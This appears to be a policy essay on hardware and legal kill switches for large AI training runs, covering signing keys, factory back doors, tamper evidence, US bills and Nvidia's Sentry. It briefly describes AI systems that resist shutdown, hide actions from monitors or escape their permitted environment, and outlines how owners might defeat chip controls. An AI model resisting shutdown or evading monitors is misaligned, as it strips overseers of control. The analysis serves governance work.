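Redundancy also protects only the off-switch. A detector like Rahman and Tajdari's would not fit into each block. If its 400 decision trees had only a hundred tests each, it would need 40,000 tests, and each of Petrie's blocks has only about 40,000 transistors. A chip would probably have one detector, or a few that shared the same sensors. An owner who forged the readings from those sensors would not have to tamper with the blocks, because the detector would register nothing wrong and continue to authorize them.

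### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals the authority's private key can issue unlimited valid licences. Every block would accept them, so 10,000 blocks would give no more protection than one.

As countermeasures, Petrie proposes keeping the key in specialised secure hardware, requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Suppose five parties each hold a share of the key and any three can sign. If each share has an independent 10% chance of being stolen during the chips' lifetime, a thief has about a 0.9% chance of getting at least three, compared with 10% for a single key.

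The same arrangement makes it easier to stop the chips by accident or on purpose. If any three of the five parties lost their shares or refused to sign, the chips would stop once their current permission expired. Requiring fewer signatures would reduce this risk but make theft easier.

Using a separate signing key for each batch of chips would limit the damage from a stolen key to that batch. Nobody, including the authority, can change a public key that is built into the circuit, so the affected chips would accept the thief's licences for as long as they worked.

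### A compromised factory

Ansari considers a back door inserted during design or manufacturing the most serious threat from states, because it could affect an entire production run. The attacker would do the work once, and owners would receive chips that were already unlocked or that someone else could shut down.

Petrie proposes checking for back doors by taking apart and imaging a random sample of the finished chips. If 1% of the chips had a back door, a sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and if all the chips had it, one would be enough. The main difficulty is recognising the back door among 80 billion transistors. Even a reliable comparison with the approved design would miss a back door that was already in that design. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification.

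Baker and colleagues see an advantage in attaching separate monitoring devices to the chips, because rival governments could vet the devices together and some versions could be added to existing chips. But someone with a stolen chip could unplug the device unless the chip were designed not to work without it.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

The signature scheme could also fail without anyone stealing a key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the U.S. standards institute. These newer schemes use different mathematics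 and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

Petrie's main block uses ECDSA, a common signature scheme that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. The announcement leaves open whether ECDSA is affected. Anyone who could forge ECDSA signatures could write licences for every block on every chip without opening any chips.

A company can replace a broken scheme on its servers with a software update, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. But nobody can update a scheme that is built into a chip's circuits. The National Security Agency (NSA), which advises on protecting the most sensitive U.S. government networks, warned about this problem in a press release reprinted in Design & Reuse, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. It said that the algorithms behind firmware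 signatures and hardware roots of trust, the fixed components on which a device's other security checks rely, may be difficult or impossible to update, and that owners may have to replace the hardware. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency's advisory stressed that being able to replace a scheme matters as much as its strength.

Replacing the chips is a poor way to fix a broken off-switch. An honest company would exchange its chips if the authority asked, but someone with stolen chips would keep them because their locks no longer worked. The mathematical weaknesses had also always existed, so another government might have found them earlier and kept them secret. The most ambitious attacker Petrie considers is a state with this kind of secret knowledge.

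Wiring a post-quantum scheme into the chip instead would be sensible, but it would not guarantee security. In November 2026, Anthropic published a separate result about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the new signature standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack does not come close to breaking the standard. Even for the smallest version, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. But the group expects the attack to improve, and Otto reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. The scheme would have to remain secure long after it was chosen, because a chip takes years to design and would then, on Petrie's assumption, work for another five.

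CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and systems in which each scheme can be replaced quickly. In a hybrid, a licence has to pass both checks, so an attacker has to break both schemes. A fixed circuit can do this, although each block would be larger. Quick replacement is harder. The chip could keep the licence check in firmware, but it would then need a permanent check on new firmware, and that check would also be hard to replace.

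Petrie's mixture of block types offers some of the protection of a hybrid, and how much depends on the proportions. Suppose a third of the 10,000 blocks used the broken scheme. An attacker who needed half of the blocks could unlock 3,333 without tampering and would have to bypass only another 1,667. If the chip had a 99.9% chance of surviving each bypass, its overall chance of survival would rise from 0.7% to 19%. If more than half of the blocks used the broken scheme, the attacker would not need to tamper with the chip.

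### What different attackers can do

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" has no useful meaning until someone specifies the attacker.

Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties would mostly look for weaknesses in the firmware or disguise their workloads. Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with such companies.

Well-funded groups outside governments could also attack chips physically with equipment that anyone can buy, especially if they worked in a country whose government didn't interfere. They would probably attack selected chips rather than a whole data centre. Petrie's billion-dollar secret project is in this group, but its budget is unusually large. With 10,000 chips to unlock, it could spend $100,000 on each.

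States have specialised laboratories and could reverse-engineer a chip completely, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to edit thousands of chips one by one. They would do better to compromise the factory, steal a key or break the cryptography, because any of these would work on many chips at once.

Ansari's standard for companies and non-state groups is that getting around the device should cost more than complying with the rules. This makes sense for a company that could apply for a licence, but it is less helpful for a terrorist group, which no authority would license. Such a group could comply only by giving up the model, so defeating the device would have to cost more than the model was worth to the group.

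### Evidence of tampering

For states, Ansari proposes a more modest standard than a tamper-proof chip, which would resist every attack. The chip would only have to be tamper-evident, meaning it shows afterwards that someone opened or altered it. The proposal is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks countries' declared nuclear material with inspections, accounts and remote surveillance. The IAEA can't stop a country from breaking its promises, but it can make others likely to find out. Evidence of tampering with chips could come from an inspection, from cutting open a sample, or from gaps in a register of who has which chips.

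Detecting tampering is much easier than preventing it, because inspectors don't need to find every altered chip. If an owner had tampered with 10,000 of 100,000 registered chips, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If only half of the altered chips showed recognisable signs, inspectors would need a sample of 59 for the same chance of finding one that did. A seal that revealed tampering on only half of the chips would therefore still be very useful, even though a lock with that success rate would be a failure.

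Tamper evidence can reveal only physical attacks. A chip that has accepted a forged licence looks like any other, and so does one with a back door built in at the factory, unless inspectors know what to look for. Tamper evidence therefore works best against circuit editing, the slowest way to unlock chips, and does little against methods that would unlock all of them at once.

It also comes too late to stop a training run. With yearly inspections, an owner could start a 100-day run the day after the inspectors left and finish it almost nine months before they returned. The other countries would learn that someone had broken the agreement, but the model would already exist, and its owner could have copied the weights elsewhere. The prospect of leaving evidence would still deter a government that feared the consequences.

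### Chips that nobody can inspect

A broken seal is evidence of tampering only if someone sees it. For declared chips, a refusal to show them to inspectors can serve as evidence instead. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could let its inspectors do the same. A country that could not produce the chips on its register would have to explain where they were.

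That works on governments that want to appear compliant, but it has little effect on a thief. The register would show that the chips were missing, but not where they were or whether anyone had unlocked them. Without access to the chips, the authorities would have to rely on people for information. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes and intelligence work, though it is hard to predict how well these would succeed. Unlocking thousands of chips would take a team of specialists, any of whom might reveal the work, but a small and loyal team might keep it secret.

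The chip could also respond to tampering on its own. According to Ansari, the sealed guarantee processor designed by Petrie and colleagues would wipe its secret keys if it detected an intrusion, and might burn out tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. This would work without an inspector or an internet connection. But the device would again have to withstand an attacker with plenty of time, who could destroy some stolen chips while learning how to open the rest. Petrie and colleagues expect a high standard of physical security to take several years to achieve, and accept that early versions may be less secure. A mechanism sensitive enough to catch a careful thief might also destroy an honest owner's chip during a repair.

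## Who would have to require it, and how long it would take

By current estimates, developing a chip with a training switch would take 18 months to four years, and such chips would take about four more years to spread. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, the first chips would arrive between mid-2028 and early 2031 and become common between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Petrie's firmware update with expiring licences could add part of the device to existing chips within a year at best. But it would only add a lock, with no way to recognise training, and an owner who kept a chip offline could avoid installing it.

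### The chips without a switch

Putting a kill switch in only some chips would do little to limit training, because a developer who wants to exceed the limit can choose chips without the switch. Most other safety devices are useful even if only some people have them. Airbags in half of all cars, for example, protect roughly half of all drivers.

It wouldn't take many. Epoch AI puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, and a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 chips. If 99% of the present stock had worn out, the remaining 157,000 chips would be enough for

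157,000 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 5.4

such runs at the same time. Selling more chips with switches would reduce the old chips' share of the total but not their number.

Better algorithms would also make the old chips more useful. Even on the fastest schedule, the new chips would take five and a half years to become common. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then, and 640 old chips could train it in 100 days. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, two chips would be enough, though that rate may well not hold for that long or for such small training runs.

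The MIRI draft treaty would keep all but the smallest clusters of old chips in monitored facilities, which requires registers and inspectors but not a kill switch. If inspectors can monitor old chips this way, they can monitor new ones too, so a kill switch would mainly protect against chips they can't find.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia designs most of the chips that would need a kill switch, and it doesn't want to build one in. Its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that its GPUs are also used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Nvidia argues that a hard-wired control creates a single point of failure, whereas good security relies on several layers so that no one weakness can shut down a system. It compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

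This is a good argument against switches that depend on an outside authority, including Petrie's licences. An automatic trigger that works without outside contact has no remote control for a hacker to take over. It would fail mainly through false alarms, which would usually affect one job at a time, unless a widely used program looked like training. But the trigger would probably need updates, and anyone who gained control of them could stop many chips at once.

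CT scanners are less of a problem because a law could exempt chips that aren't made for AI data centres, although people might then train models on the exempt chips.

Nvidia also distinguishes kill switches from features such as "find my phone", which are optional and under the user's control. But its own limiter on cryptocurrency mining was neither optional nor under the user's control. The limiter differed from a kill switch because Nvidia announced it openly and chose the rule itself, but the company has been willing to sell chips that restrict their owners.

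### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. It encrypted people's communications but let the government decrypt them with stored copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws in the design, and many users didn't trust a device with a government backdoor.

The most detailed reply is in *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. It defends a proposed law under which exporters would check the location of AI chips, and gives three differences from Clipper:

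- Location checks can run in software, while Clipper needed new hardware.
- They don't give anyone access to the user's data.
- Companies would run them openly, while Clipper's algorithms were secret.

These points apply well to location checks but much less well to a training switch. The switch would need new hardware and would have to monitor what the chip was doing, and a government or treaty body would set the rule. Secrecy is the only one of these problems that is easy to avoid, because the designers could publish everything. The fact sheet agrees with Nvidia that chips shouldn't have kill switches.

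A better reply is that a training switch doesn't need a key that opens private messages. Someone who stole the signing key for Petrie's licences could unlock chips but couldn't read anything on them. The theft would defeat the purpose of the switch, but it would do less harm to honest users than theft of the Clipper keys, which could have let the thief read their communications.

Nvidia warns that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology. A foreign customer has little reason to care whether the US government can read its data or only shut down its computers.

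### Location checks in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which the fact sheet defends, is the closest Congress has come to requiring a control on AI chips. It is meant to stop smuggling. The fact sheet cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, almost five times as many as a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need.

The first version of the *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) went further towards a kill switch than the later ones. Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed requiring exported AI chips to verify their location within 180 days of the law's passage. He also wanted the Commerce Department to study how to check a chip's workload and how to change the way illicitly acquired chips function. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted changing the way chips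 function as slowing them down or giving them a kill switch.

Both ideas are missing from the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill in June. Under a new clause, nothing in the text directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip outside an approved area.)

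The fact sheet calls this clause an explicit ban. The clause's wording is a little weaker, because a law that doesn't direct the Secretary to require something doesn't necessarily forbid it. But a Secretary who used this law to demand a training switch would go against its fairly obvious intention and would probably end up in court.

Two other clauses make the law a poor starting point for a training limit. The Secretary could not use it to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and its requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. Unlike a smuggling law, a limit on dangerous training would have to cover those chips, because several of the leading AI companies are American.

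### How the location checks would work

Exporters could meet the requirement in several ways, including inspections at the customer's site, regular assurances from a trusted company that keeps control of the chips, or a "ping" location check, in which a server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 0.8 milliseconds can be at most 80 kilometres away. The fact sheet gives the method's accuracy as 50 miles, which is roughly the same distance.

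The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply to the ping, but can't make it seem closer as long as the chip's secret key is safe, because no signal can travel faster than light. Training detection has no such physical guarantee. The ping also doesn't affect the chip's work, so a smuggled chip would keep running after failing the check.

Some of the groundwork would still be useful for a training switch. The June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported AI chip. It would also require yearly assessments of how easily someone could tamper with the security mechanisms and what large-scale tampering would cost. Designers of training switches could use those cost estimates.

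### What the deadlines allow

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the long deadlines in the version that a House committee approved in March. The June version has similar deadlines. If it became law in December 2026, the Secretary would have until December 2027 to introduce the first requirements and until December 2028 to assess possible improvements. The Secretary could then take until December 2030 to make those improvements compulsory, or could decide against them.

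Rehman also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrived. The deadlines are maximums, so the Commerce Department could act faster. But if simple location checks and their improvements can take four years, a switch that needs new circuits would probably take much longer.

The industry disputes even the location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond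 to requests for comment.

### The defence bill of December 2026

The idea has had broad support in Congress. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0. The bill then became part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill.

House leaders published the text of that bill on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act is in the House's final version and that Congress is expected to pass the bill soon. The final wording may differ from the June amendment.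 A former White House official told Reuters that negotiators had softened another chip measure in the same bill.

That measure, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A third, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least 18 months. All three measures concern who may have advanced chips or the machines to make them, and none limits what a chip's owner may train.

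American law alone would also be a weak basis for a training switch, because buyers could turn to chips from other countries. The June text already allows for such competition by letting the Secretary waive its requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened American competitiveness and too many foreign chips lacked similar mechanisms. A training switch restricts a chip's owner far more than a location check does, so it would give customers a stronger reason to buy elsewhere. The switch would work only if every country that designs advanced AI chips, including China, agreed to it.

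### Orders to AI companies

Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would let the government order an AI developer to stop its system.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After a serious incident | When a catastrophe is imminent |
| Stops public use of a model | Yes | Yes |
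| Stops use inside the company | Unclear | Yes |
| Stops training | No | Yes |
| How long an order lasts | No limit given | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable orders of up to 90 days |
| Company must be able to shut its system down | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Highest daily fine for disobeying an order | $20 million | $10 million |

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a training kill switch, because the Secretary could interrupt a training run. The Secretary could do this only if there was a danger of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An official can consider test results, warnings from employees and the developer's plans, none of which a chip can interpret, but the official has to find out about the danger in time.

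The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order after certain incidents, including unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people and an AI system that resisted shutdown or hid its actions from a monitor. The government would then verify that the company had obeyed the order, a step that the FRONTIER Act lacks.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers models that cost $100 million or more to train, as James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports. In August 2026, an H100 cost about $3.38 an hour to rent. If it performed 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, $100 million would buy

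(100,000,000 ÷ 3.38) × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

As chips get cheaper, the same sum will buy more FLOP, and better algorithms will get more capability from each FLOP. Both changes would loosen the limit, though the government could revise its definitions every year.

The bill also applies only to companies that offer such models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. A company that trained a powerful model in private and sold nothing would be exempt. These limits are a reasonable way to spare small businesses, but they leave out the secret projects that worry supporters of a kill switch in the chip.

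The two bills would also partly conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for the government to suspend a developer because of an imminent catastrophe, unless another law expressly referred to it. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference, although a small amendment could fix this.

Both bills address companies and their models, not chips, so neither would help against someone with stolen chips. The government would have to find that person before it could deliver an order.

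### California and Britain

Feldgoise and colleagues include a California measure among recent proposals for AI kill switches. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Such an order directs state agencies, so it can't by itself make Nvidia redesign its chips. The British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

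Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers haven't specified who would use such a switch, what it would shut off, or when its use would be justified. The designers of an automatic trigger would have to decide all of this before the chip left the factory. That would prevent arguments in an emergency, but a bad decision would be much harder to correct than a bad order from an official.

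### The switch that Nvidia does sell

A year after rejecting kill switches, Nvidia announced Sentry, a hardware product that stops AI agents that break out of their permitted environment. According to Lacsina, a software layer called OpenShell controls which files, networks and tools an agent may use, and allows none by default. If an agent gets past these restrictions, Nvidia says, Sentry can isolate and stop it within milliseconds.

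Sentry runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4, where the agent can't reach it. This resembles the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose. So one part of their design, a second processor that can interrupt AI work, is already on the market.

But Sentry's processor enforces rules about access and doesn't limit training. A customer who used a cluster to train a very large model would presumably not set it off, however many FLOP the run took.

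Sentry is also consistent with Nvidia's 2025 statement, because customers who fear their own agents install it and want it to work. A training limit, however, would have to restrain the customers themselves, who could reconfigure or unplug Sentry.

### Where to put the stop

Feldgoise and colleagues compare kill switches at different levels by who controls each one and how much it would disrupt. They recommend looking for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, and note that the right measure depends on the danger. Blocking accounts may be enough to stop a criminal who uses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broad measures at once.

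The table applies the same questions to a forbidden training run.

| Place | Who would stop the run | What else would stop | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company training the model | Nothing | The company refuses or hides the run |
| Cloud provider | The company renting out the chips | Perhaps the customer's other jobs | The developer owns its chips or splits the run among providers |
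| Data centre | The operator, or whoever supplies the power | Everything in the building | Nobody knows what the building is for |
| Chip | The trigger, without an order | Other work on the same chip | The chip has no switch, or its owner has defeated it |

The developer can stop training most precisely. Its engineers know better than anyone what they are training, and they can end one run and save the weights without affecting anything else. A cloud provider knows less about the work, but it has its own measurements and can close an account without the customer's consent. Cutting the power to a data centre requires no knowledge of the software, but it stops every other customer's work.

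These three switches already exist in some form, and a government could require companies to keep them ready without waiting for new chips. They would cover most known large training runs. Their common weakness is that somebody has to notice the run, decide that it must stop, and reach a person who is able and willing to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues list who controls the mechanism and how to contact them among the questions an authority has to answer before it issues an order.

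Only a trigger in the chip would need none of that. It could act in a hidden building, without a connection, against the wishes of everyone present, and before anyone outside knew about the run. That would be valuable if the other switches had failed, but for years to come the chips in such a building would probably have been sold without a trigger.
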